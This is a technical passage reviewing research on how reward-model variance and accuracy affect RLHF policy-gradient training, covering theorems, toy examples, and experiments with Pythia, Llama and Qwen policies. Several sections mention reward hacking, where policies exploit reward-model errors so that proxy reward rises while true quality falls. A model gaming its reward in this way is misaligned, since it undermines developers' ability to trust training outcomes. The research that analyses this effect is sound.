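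| Reward used in training | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rate of ground truth gain | Time to gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat model | 6 of 6 | 0.00018 | 0.00135 | 69 |
| Swapped model | 5 of 6 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 2.0 |
| Ground truth | 6 of 6 | 0.11 | 0.034 | 2.8 |

Nearly all of the flat model's score range lies between D and the other three outputs, but the policy almost never writes D. On the other three, the model's score is 0.96 plus 0.04 times the ground truth reward, so training on it follows the same path as training on the ground truth, but 25 times more slowly.

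A learning rate 25 times as high would fix this if the gradients were exact and there were only one prompt, but in a batch it would also enlarge the other prompts' contributions.

At first, training on the swapped model works better than training on the ground truth. Most of the early gain comes from lowering A's probability, and the swapped model scores B one point above A, twice the true gap. Shang and colleagues study more generally when errors help in this way.

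The swapped model's advantage is temporary. It gives its highest reward to B, so the ground truth reward levels off near 0.5, while training on either of the other rewards leads to C, which has a ground truth reward of 1. Training on the ground truth overtakes training on the swapped model after about 6 units of time, but training on the flat model takes about 185. In any run shorter than that, the swapped model produces a better policy than the flat model, even though it ranks the outputs less accurately.

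For tabular policies with one training prompt, the lower bound on these times is $2(1-e^{-g/2})/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is now the initial variance on that prompt. For a gain of 0.1, the bound is 7.2 for the flat model, 0.22 for the swapped model and 0.29 for the ground truth. The true times are nine to ten times as long, so here the bound gets the ratios between the models about right.

### Fast and slow teachers at almost any accuracy

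The second theorem in the paper turns this kind of example into a general statement about tabular policies. Pick any initial policy, any number $T\ge 1$, any way of choosing the pairs on which to measure accuracy, and almost any two accuracy values. Then there is a reward model with the first accuracy for which

$$t_g \ge 2|\mathcal S|\,\big(1-e^{-g/2}\big)\,T,$$

where $t_g$ now refers to ground truth reward and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of training prompts. Since $T$ can be as large as one likes, training can be arbitrarily slow. There is also a reward model with the second accuracy for which

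$$t_g \le \frac{4|\mathcal S|}{(1-\rho)^4}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^g)}-\frac1\rho\right).$$

Here $y^g$ is an output whose ground truth reward exceeds the initial average by more than $g$. The number $\rho$ is the probability of $y^g$ that would guarantee the gain even if all other outputs had the worst possible reward, −1. The second accuracy must be achievable by a reward model that ranks $y^g$ first.

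In the extreme case, the slow reward model ranks every pair correctly, and the fast one ranks every pair wrongly except those that compare $y^g$ with a worse output. With $|\mathcal Y|$ possible outputs, the fast model's accuracy is then at most $2/|\mathcal Y|$, which is practically zero for a language model.

Razin and colleagues build the slow model by placing all scores in a band of width $1/T$, in whatever order gives the desired accuracy. The variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and the lower bound for tabular policies implies that training is slow. They build the fast model by giving $y^g$ a score of 1 and every other output a score between 0 and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^g)$. The average score is at least $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^g)$, so every output except $y^g$ starts below average and $y^g$ steadily gains probability.

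Squeezing all the scores together has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The paper also covers the case where the slow model has low variance only for the initial policy, for example because it gives a high score to an output that this policy almost never writes. The flat model does the same thing with a low score on D. Such a model appears to distinguish clearly between outputs when tested on a varied set.

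At almost every level of accuracy, including 100%, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models teach badly. The theorem compares only how long training takes to reach a fixed gain, not where training ends. That is the right comparison when developers stop after a few passes over the prompts. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, because an inaccurate reward model is more likely to lead to reward hacking.

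The guarantee of fast training is weak. In the four-output example, with C as $y^g$ and a gain of 0.1, the upper bound on training time is about 3,050 units, while the flat model, which is supposed to be slow, takes 69. The gap between the two reward models is guaranteed only when $T$ is very large. The guarantee also requires a tiny KL coefficient $\lambda$, because the permitted value shrinks with the logarithm of the rarest output's probability. In the example, $\lambda$ would have to be below 0.000005, a ten-thousandth of the value used in the experiments.

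### The better reward model can depend on the policy

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a different initial policy can reverse the comparison. Suppose the policy in the example wrote D half the time, and A, B and C half as often as before. The flat model separates D from the others by almost 2 points. Because the policy now writes D often, this gap raises the flat model's reward variance from 0.00018 to 0.97, compared with 0.56 for the swapped model. Ground truth reward initially rises at a rate of 0.21 under the flat model and 0.15 under the swapped one.

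The third theorem compares only policies with the same expected ground truth reward, so the reversal cannot be explained by the policy that often writes D being worse. Suppose two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$, are each better than the initial average by more than $g$. One reward model scores $y_1$ at 1 and everything else at −1, and another does the same for $y_2$.

Now consider a policy that writes $y_1$ with at least some fixed probability $c$ and $y_2$ with probability at most $1/T^2$. The reward model that favours $y_1$ achieves the gain within a time that depends on $c$ and $g$ but not on $T$, provided that the KL coefficient is again small enough. The reward model that favours $y_2$ gives almost everything this policy writes a score of −1. Its variance is at most $8/T^2$, and the gain takes at least

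$$\frac{|\mathcal S|}{\sqrt2}\big(1-e^{-g/2}\big)\,T.$$

For a policy that often writes $y_2$ and rarely writes $y_1$, the two reward models trade places.

These reward models each tie nearly all pairs of outputs, so neither would do well on an accuracy test. The theorem also does not show how often a reversal happens between reward models used in practice. The example with D shows that a reversal can happen even when one of the two reward models ranks perfectly. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score, regardless of which policy it will train, cannot capture such reversals.

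### Best-of-N needs only the ranking

None of this applies to best-of-N sampling. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting no reward model does better on average than one that ranks perfectly. Their proof is that whatever $N$ candidates the policy produces, such a model picks the one with the highest ground truth reward, so no other reward model can do better with the same candidates.

With the original policy from the example and $N=4$, the flat model picks C whenever C is among the four candidates, which happens 34% of the time, and otherwise picks B if B is available. Its selected output has an average ground truth reward of 0.61. The swapped model never picks C when B is available, and its average is 0.49. The flat model is therefore better for best-of-4 but worse for a short run of policy-gradient training, with the same policy and prompt.

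### From tabular policies to language models

The first theorem covers ordinary neural language models, but the other two assume tabular policies because it is hard to prove that neural networks train fast. The tabular assumption probably exaggerates the harm that low reward variance does on a single prompt, since a neural network can carry over some of what it learns from prompts where the reward model separates the outputs well. The first theorem allows for this because it depends on the average variance over all training prompts.

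All three theorems also assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can be much larger than the signal. This noise still changes the parameters, so the proofs do not strictly limit how much a real policy changes, but there is no reason to expect the noise to improve the policy. Sampling therefore probably makes low variance more harmful than the theorems imply. Only experiments can test how much of this analysis applies to real training.

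### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on 10,000 example answers. They used 33,135 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, to train reward models and another 8,284 for the policy-gradient stage. They relabelled all the preferences with ArmoRM, a strong public reward model that served as the ground truth.

The experiments used five reward models that differed only in their training data. The preference pairs came from the initial policy's own outputs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and from other models' answers in UltraFeedback for the rest. A sixth, artificial reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy-gradient prompts. This flattened ArmoRM still ranks every pair correctly.

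To put all the rewards on a common scale, the team scored ten outputs of the initial policy for each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by their overall standard deviation. This scaling cannot undo the flattening, because rewards on the flattened prompts still vary less than rewards on the others.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
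| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The ground truth, ArmoRM, has a lower variance among answers to the same prompt than any of the five learned models. After the rescaling, each model's scores have a total variance of about 1, but only about a quarter of ArmoRM's is among answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, since the answers to some all score high and the answers to others all score low. This part contributes nothing to training because the advantage compares an answer only with others for the same prompt.

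The team then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, sampling two outputs per prompt. They defined an epoch as half the prompts, so this was three passes over the data. They repeated each run three times and correlated the properties of the six reward models with the gains after the first epoch.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with proxy reward gain | Correlation with ground truth gain |
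|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Variance predicted the rise in proxy reward almost perfectly, as the theory suggests. The best predictor of the ground truth gain was a simple average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of output. This makes sense because variance helps the policy increase the proxy reward, and accuracy makes that increase more likely to raise the ground truth reward too.

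These correlations come from six reward models, and the artificial one, the flattened ArmoRM, strongly influences them. Among the five learned models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so comparing those five cannot show which property made some of them work better. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends on the flattened ArmoRM, which the team designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

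It does show that perfect ranking is not enough. Only one order of ground truth gains after the first epoch fits the published rank correlations. The model with 50% on-policy data came first, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%. The flattened ArmoRM, which ranks perfectly, came fifth, ahead of only the model trained without on-policy data. The reward model with the highest variance came third, so slightly lower variance with much better off-policy accuracy worked better.

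The result for ground truth reward is weaker in the follow-up experiments, which all used the smaller Pythia-1B. These experiments again compared five learned reward models and a flattened one.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, as above | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, finetuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
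| Pythia-1B, another model as ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another way of rescaling rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. None of the correlations between variance and ground truth gain for Pythia-1B is close to that. Variance remained a good predictor of proxy reward gain, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.94. The lowest value is for the policy finetuned on UltraFeedback, where the five learned models had similar variances, so there was little variation to correlate with the gain.

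In the experiments, as in the four-output example, training on some learned reward models initially raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Here the true reward was ArmoRM's score, and the effect appeared during the first couple of epochs. The lead was largest for the Pythia-1B policy finetuned on UltraFeedback, where the learned models' variances were between 0.69 and 0.76 and ArmoRM's was 0.32.

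With longer training, the order reversed. Under the learned reward models, ground truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given ground truth reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

Razin and colleagues report that other learning rates, KL coefficients and degrees of flattening did not noticeably change these trends. A developer who can train only briefly may do better with a less accurate reward model that separates the policy's outputs well, but longer training requires the accuracy.

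### Four public reward models

To test whether the best reward model depends on the policy, the team used each of four public reward models to train six policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward models had very different scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of ranking accuracy. The table gives the increase in ground truth reward after two epochs of RLOO, with the RewardBench score in the first row.

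| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
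| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three reward models are each the best teacher for at least one policy. The clearest reversal is between RM-Tulu-V2-8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. The Tulu model was the better teacher for Llama-3.2-1B (0.320 to 0.278) but the worse one for Pythia-2.8B (0.131 to 0.167). Both gaps are much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Many of the other differences are less clear. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all four results lie within 0.008 of one another, and the standard deviation between runs is up to 0.007. When the team repeated the Llama-3.2-1B experiment with GRPO, the Tulu model's lead disappeared. The reward model with the best RewardBench score was also the best teacher for four of the six policies, so the benchmark was a useful but imperfect guide here.

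RM-Gemma-2B shows that high reward variance is not enough for a reward model to teach well. For all six policies, it had the highest reward variance, and training on it produced the largest gain in proxy reward. But its on-policy accuracy was only 64% to 68%, against 70% to 76% for the other reward models, and training on it produced the lowest or second-lowest ground truth reward for every policy.

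Variance and accuracy together do not fully explain the results. For Pythia-1B, the two GRM models had the same on-policy accuracy, 70.0%. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had higher variance, 0.528 against 0.405, and higher off-policy accuracy, 83.8% against 80.2%. It should therefore have taught at least as well as the other model, but it raised ground truth reward by less, 0.148 against 0.176. With GRPO the gap was wider, at 0.067 against 0.131.

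The formula from the four-output example suggests why. The early gain is a sum over outputs of the squared probability times both advantages. Neither variance nor accuracy determines that sum, because it also depends on which outputs the reward model misjudges, in which direction, and how often the policy produces them.

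## Which reward errors slow training, which do nothing and which help

Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on training. Harmful errors slow the rise in ground truth reward or reverse it, and benign errors make almost no difference. Beneficial errors bring the policy close to the best possible ground truth reward sooner than training on the ground truth itself would. The same wrong score can be harmful for one policy and benign for another, because its effect also depends on how likely the policy is to produce the output and how much that output resembles others.

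### How an output's logit changes

A tabular policy gives every output its own logit, so it cannot represent similarity between outputs. The paper therefore uses linear softmax policies, in which each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and its logit is the inner product $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$ with the trainable parameters $\theta$. A tabular policy is the special case in which the feature vectors are orthonormal.

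For a linear softmax policy, the gradient of expected proxy reward is the sum of all feature vectors, each multiplied by its output's probability and advantage. Under gradient flow the parameters move along this sum, and taking the inner product with $\phi(y)$ gives the change in the logit of $y$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle = \pi_\theta(y)\,A_{\mathrm P}(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi_\theta(z)\,A_{\mathrm P}(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle.$$

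The first term is the output's own contribution, its probability times its advantage, as in the tabular case. The sum contains the contributions of other outputs. An output with an above-average reward raises the logits of outputs with similar features and lowers those of outputs whose features point in the opposite direction.

### Errors that make almost no difference

Gradient flow never lowers the expected proxy reward, so an output that scores below the average at the start stays below it, and its own contribution to its logit is negative throughout training. For example, if the initial average is 0.2 and the reward model gives 0.1 to an output whose true reward is −1, the score is far too high and may rank the output above many better ones, but training still pushes its logit down.

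There are two exceptions. If the underrated output is the best one, training lowers its probability instead of raising it. And if a bad output closely resembles highly rewarded outputs, their contributions to the training update can outweigh its own. Even a benign error can change the speed of training, because the wrong score enters the average used to calculate every advantage. Ranking accuracy counts mistakes among below-average outputs as heavily as mistakes at the top, so Shang and colleagues propose "harm-aware" versions of it.

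Wrong scores on improbable outputs are also benign, at least for a while. Suppose that the proxy and the ground truth differ only on a set of outputs $\mathcal Z$, by at most $\Delta$, and that two copies of the same initial policy train for a time $T$, one on each reward. The paper's result amounts to

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\mathrm P},\pi_{\mathrm G}\big)\le \tfrac12\,\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal Z),$$

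where TV is the total variation distance between the two trained policies, $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal Z)$ is the initial probability of the misjudged outputs.

The exponent comes from two steps of the proof. First, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no logit can change faster than $2B^2$, and the probability of $\mathcal Z$ can grow by a factor of at most $e^{4B^2T}$. Second, the wrong scores affect the gradient only in proportion to this probability, which pushes the two copies slightly apart. Because the gradient depends on the parameters, this gap can then widen by a factor of up to $e^{6B^2T}$.

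With $B=1$ and the largest possible error, $\Delta=2$, keeping the two policies within 1% of each other requires an initial probability below about $4.5\times10^{-7}$ for $T=1$ and $2.1\times10^{-11}$ for $T=2$. Each extra unit of training time lowers this limit by a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee covers only very short runs.

The bound is much too pessimistic for a tabular policy. In the earlier example of full optimisation, an output with an initial probability of one in 10,000 and an undeserved lead of $10\lambda$ ended up with 69% of the probability. The exact optimum multiplies the output's weight by $e^{10}$ however rare it is, but policy gradient moves towards that optimum in steps that shrink with the output's probability. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the lead is 0.5. Without a KL penalty, the output's probability $p$ then grows at a rate between $0.5p^2$ and $p^2$ while it is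 small. The output takes 10,000 to 20,000 units of training time to become common, and after 100 units its probability has risen by about 1% of its initial value. The penalty would slow this growth further. A reward model can therefore have a disastrous optimum because of one rare output and still be safe to train against for a short time.

This protection is weaker when outputs share features. If a rare bad output resembles a common output that scores well, training on the common output also raises the bad output's logit, at a rate that does not depend on how rare the bad output is. The bad output's probability can then grow exponentially while the common output scores above average.

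### How a mediocre output stalls training

Training can shift probability from a rare excellent output to a likely mediocre one, as in the earlier example with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Shang and colleagues simulated this with five outputs, orthonormal features and exact gradients. The best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The mediocre output starts with half the probability, the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%, and the bad ones share the rest. They trained each starting policy once on these true rewards and once on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

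Training on the true rewards made the policy concentrate on the mediocre output and stagnate, while training on the proxy moved it directly to the best output. The gap in training time widened as the best output's initial probability fell. A repeat with sampled gradients showed the same pattern.

The formulas for gradient flow give the following values for the policy that starts with 5% probability on the best output. The last row comes from solving the equations numerically.

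| | True rewards | Mediocre output scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial change in the best output's logit | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Initial change in the mediocre output's logit | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Initial change in the best output's probability | −0.004 | 0.006 |
| Initial reward variance | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Initial change in expected ground truth reward | 0.23 | −0.009 |
| Time to reach a ground truth reward of 0.9 | about 35,000 | about 17 |

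Under the true rewards, the mediocre output's logit at first rises eight times as fast as the best one's. The best output's logit is rising too, but its probability falls from 5% to about 0.02% before it recovers. If it had stayed at 5% and competed only with the mediocre output, escape would have taken roughly 50 units by the earlier formula for leaving a gravity well, so the fall causes nearly all of the delay. When the best output starts at 15%, its probability falls only to about 6%, and reaching 0.9 takes about 150 units.

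The bad outputs prolong the stall by keeping the mediocre output's advantage positive, which Mei and Osband call self-trapping.

Initial reward variance is a misleading predictor of training speed here, because the proxy trains faster than the true rewards despite having less than a quarter of their variance. Shang and colleagues explain that training on the true rewards is slow because the variance collapses later, once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre output. The analysis by Razin and colleagues still holds, since low variance does slow training at that stage, but measuring the variance before training would not have revealed the problem.

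The error helps only if training lasts longer than about 12 units of time. Until then, training on the true rewards gives a higher ground truth reward. The proxy at first slightly lowers the ground truth reward, because it makes an output that is better than the policy's average less likely. In the previous section's four-output example, the swapped model made the opposite error. It overrated a mediocre output, which gave a quick early gain that soon levelled off. Whether it helps to overrate or underrate a mediocre output therefore depends on how long training lasts.

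### The proof in four steps

Mei and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that a policy needs a long time to leave an output that is nearly certain. Shang and colleagues study how concentrated a policy becomes on such an output in the first place. Their theorem covers orthonormal features and three levels of reward, as in the simulation. In this case an output's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\Big(\pi(y)A(y)-\sum_z\pi(z)^2A(z)\Big),$$

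so an output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by probability. Let $p$ be the best output's initial probability and $m$ the mediocre output's current probability. The proof for training on the true rewards goes as follows.

1. While expected reward is clearly below the mediocre output's reward, the bad outputs lose probability. The best output loses probability too, because its logit rises more slowly than the average. The mediocre output gains everything they lose.
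2. The best output's probability falls at a relative rate of at least $0.3\,m^2A_m$, where $A_m$ is the mediocre output's advantage. The probability outside the mediocre output, $1-m$, falls at a relative rate of at most $2.1\,m^2A_m$, which is seven times as large. Whenever $1-m$ shrinks by a factor of 128, the best output's probability therefore at least halves, since $128^{1/7}=2$.
3. By the time $1-m$ has fallen to order $p^{7/13}$, the best output's probability is at most of order $p\cdot(p^{7/13})^{1/7}=p^{14/13}$. It is now so rare that it keeps losing probability until $1-m$ is also of order $p^{14/13}$.
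4. Near certainty, $1-m$ can grow no faster than in proportion to its own square. Leaving the mediocre output therefore takes a time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$.

If the proxy gives the mediocre output the lowest reward, every output except the best starts below the average reward. The best output's probability then rises from the beginning, at a rate at least proportional to the square of that probability, and training takes at most order $1/p$. The difference between the two training times grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

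The theorem gives little indication of how large the benefit is in practice. The ratio of the two orders is $p^{-1/13}$, which is only 2.9 when $p$ is one in a million. The constants in the bounds matter much more. For the rewards in the simulation and a target of 0.9, the bounds guarantee that the wrong score helps only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. The proof also assumes that the mediocre output starts with at least 88% of the probability, so it covers only how a policy that already favours an output becomes nearly certain of it. The simulated policy gave the mediocre output only 50%, yet training with the true rewards still took about 2,000 times as long as with the proxy. The effect is therefore more common and much larger than the theorem can guarantee.

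The result is also relevant to the older $1/t$ guarantee, which depends on the best output's lowest probability during training. A mediocre output can drive this probability arbitrarily close to zero.

### Similar outputs can reverse the result

With other feature vectors, the sum in the logit equation matters. Shang and colleagues repeated the simulation with the best output at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%, changing only the inner product between their feature vectors. The best output's vector had length 1.5 and the mediocre one's had length 1.

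| Inner product | Initial change in the best output's logit | Initial change in the mediocre output's logit |
|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

When the inner product is negative, raising the mediocre output's logit directly lowers the best output's logit, and the simulated policy stalled for longer. The lower bound on training time also grows faster as $p$ shrinks, with an exponent between 14/13 and 15/13. For some initial policies, expected reward never reaches the mediocre output's reward, although some parameters would make the best output almost certain.

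When the inner product is positive, raising the probability of the mediocre output also raises that of the best output, and the simulated policy reached the best output without getting stuck. The paper proves that training on the true rewards then takes at most order $1/p$ time, provided that the best output's vector is longer than the mediocre output's and the inner product lies between their squared lengths.

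If the best output and the mediocre one are similar enough, giving the mediocre one a low score does lasting damage. Training lowers the mediocre output's logit, but the shared features lower the best output's logit too, and the best output never becomes the more likely of the two. With rewards of 1 and 0.8 and an initial probability of 90% on the mediocre output, ground truth reward stays below 0.82 however long training lasts. An error that helps when the outputs are unrelated therefore does harm when they are closely related. A correct program probably shares most of what a network has to learn with a copy that has one bug, but not with a polite refusal.

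### Errors that do harm

The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. Full optimisation then favours the bad output, which can result in reward hacking. A bad output scored above the initial average but below the best output can also do harm if it starts out more likely than the best output. This follows from the theorem about mediocre outputs by swapping the two reward functions.

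The simulation also applies here, with the two rewards exchanged. If the likely output has a ground truth reward of −1 but the reward model gives it 0.8, training on the reward model takes tens of thousands of units of time to reach a ground truth reward of 0.9, whereas training on the ground truth reward would take about 19. During the stall, expected proxy reward rises from 0 to about 0.8 while ground truth reward falls from −0.9 to nearly −1.

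Shang and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the best output still has the highest score and the policy eventually finds it. In a run of ordinary length, a developer would see no difference between the two. To detect the problem, the developer would need to check whether the reward model gives an above-average score to something bad that the policy already writes often. Checking that the reward model puts the best answer first would not reveal the problem.

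### Partial credit for partly correct answers

The theorems assume a single prompt, a linear softmax policy, exact gradients and no KL penalty. In a neural network, the features change during training, and a reward error on one prompt can affect the answers to others. Shang and colleagues therefore tested one prediction on language models, using tasks where a program checks the answer.

Such tasks often have several requirements, and developers must decide how much reward to give an answer that meets only some of them. *ImpRIF* (2026), for instance, trains models to follow complex instructions with a reward equal to the fraction of constraints that the answer satisfies, and checks each constraint with code. The usual argument for partial credit is that all-or-nothing rewards are too sparse. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025)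 makes this argument for models that solve problems by writing code, and gives a failed attempt partial credit according to how closely its code resembles that of successful attempts in the same group. If the whole group fails, no attempt gets credit, so the method does not help with problems that the model never solves.

The theory of mediocre outputs implies that partial credit can slow training. If only fully correct answers are useful, partial credit gives a middling reward to bad outputs. When the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones, it may get stuck writing partly correct answers.

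The team took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and added the same two constraints from IFBench, a test of instruction following, to every prompt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 outputs for each of 16 prompts per step. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint. The other, a binary reward, gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

One pair of constraints differed greatly in difficulty. The response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. With partial credit, the policy learned only the easier constraint, whereas with the binary reward it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct answers. For example, if one answer in 10,000 satisfies both constraints, a batch of 1,536 answers has only a 14% chance of containing one.

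The other pair of constraints was to include exactly 13 numbers and to put every word on a new line. The model initially satisfied the two about equally often, and both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same difference between uneven and even pairs.

Once every answer satisfies the easy constraint, partial credit gives a reward of 0.5 or 1, and the binary reward is 0 or 1. GRPO's normalisation makes the two equivalent. This suggests that the policy lost its chance of learning the hard constraint earlier, while it was learning the easy one, which fits the theory that the best output becomes rarer while the mediocre one takes over.

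The paper's appendix also reports counterexamples with Qwen3-1.7B. One pair of constraints required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. Another required a verb at the start and the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50. Both pairs were initially uneven, but with partial credit the policy learned both constraints quickly. With the binary reward, it learned both constraints of one pair and failed on the other. Such failures were common when the model almost never satisfied both constraints initially.

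Feature similarity may explain these cases. Suppose each constraint depends on its own parameter, and the policy satisfies the easy one with probability $a$ and the hard one, independently, with probability $b$. Expected reward under partial credit is $(a+b)/2$, so the hard constraint's logit rises at the rate $b(1-b)/2$, regardless of $a$. An answer that satisfies both constraints shares a feature with one that satisfies only the easy constraint, so raising the probability of one answer can also raise the probability of the other.

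Under the binary reward, expected reward is $ab$, and the hard constraint's logit rises at the rate $ab(1-b)$. This is faster than with partial credit only if the policy already satisfies the easy constraint more than half the time. The easy constraint's logit rises at the rate $ba(1-a)$. If $b$ is 0.001, this is 500 times slower than with partial credit, so partial credit is the better choice, at least to begin with. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (2026) on models that almost never gave a fully correct answer at first. These models did better when training started with partial credit and switched to the binary reward later than when it used the binary reward throughout.

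## Ways to strengthen a weak training signal

When a reward model gives the policy's outputs nearly equal rewards, developers can do more supervised finetuning on the policy, or change the rewards, the prompts or the reward model. Most proposals for the latter changes aim to raise reward variance, because low variance makes training slow. But raising variance does not always help, since the added variance can come from the reward model's errors as easily as from real differences in quality.

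### Multiplying the rewards by a constant

Multiplying every reward by a constant $c$ raises reward variance, but it scales the sampling noise by the same factor as the expected gradient. For the earlier policy with a million equally likely outputs, the exact gradient has length 0.0005, while an estimate from one sampled output has length about 0.5. The noise is a thousand times as large as the exact gradient for any $c$, and reducing it to the gradient's size would require averaging over about a million samples.

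Razin and colleagues tried scaling the rewards in preliminary experiments, and it did not change the trends in their results. They think subtler forms of scaling might still help if developers also sample more outputs per prompt. The training algorithm often cancels a constant scaling factor $c$. GRPO divides it out exactly, and Adam largely cancels it. With Adam and RLOO, the main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty, because multiplying the rewards by $c$ moves the optimum just as dividing the KL coefficient $\lambda$ by $c$ would.

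Scaling cannot correct the reward model's errors either. For the policy's outputs to one prompt, the proxy reward splits into a part that follows the ground truth and an error $e$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$r_{\mathrm P} = a + b\,r_{\mathrm G} + e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[r_{\mathrm P}] = b^2\,\mathrm{Var}[r_{\mathrm G}] + \mathrm{Var}[e].$$

Multiplying the reward by $c$ enlarges both parts of the variance by the same factor, so their shares stay the same. To make the reward model more effective for training, a remedy has to raise the first part's share or give more weight to prompts where that share is already high.

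### Adjusting the rewards within a group

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, spread out the rewards of a group of sampled outputs while keeping their order and average. Let the original rewards be $r_1\ge\dots\ge r_n$, let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest rewards allowed, and let $p_i$ be each output's probability under the initial policy, rescaled so that the group's probabilities sum to one. The adjusted rewards $z_i$ solve

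$$\max_z \sum_i p_i z_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad m\le z_i\le M,\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\quad z_1\ge\dots\ge z_n.$$

Because the average is fixed, maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance. The sum of squares is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region. A region defined by limits on 100 numbers can have $2^{100}$ corners, or about $10^{30}$, and no known method is fast for every problem of this kind.

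Here the order constraint removes nearly all the corners. Yang and colleagues prove that at each remaining corner the top outputs get $M$, the bottom ones get $m$, and any in between share one value. That leaves about $n^2/2$ candidates. Their algorithm starts with every output at the average, then moves outputs from the two ends to the limits as long as the variance rises. With 10,000 sorted rewards it took one second, while checking every candidate took 28 minutes. In practice, either method is fast enough because groups are so small.

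Their lemmas also imply that the best solution leaves at most one output between the two limits. The original scores therefore affect the result only through their order and average. The table below shows a group of four equally likely outputs with rewards between 0 and 1. Its last two columns give the advantages that GRPO computes.

| Output | Original reward | Adjusted reward | Original advantage | Adjusted advantage |
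|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.70 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.62 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.87 |
| Worst | 0.20 | 0 | −1.70 | −1.12 |

The variance rises from 0.038 to 0.223. But the gap between the second and third outputs grows from 0.02 to 0.88, while the gap between the third and the worst shrinks from 0.40 to 0.12. Training now discourages the third output, although it scored above average. If the reward model's typical error is larger than 0.02, which of the two middle outputs training encourages depends on chance.

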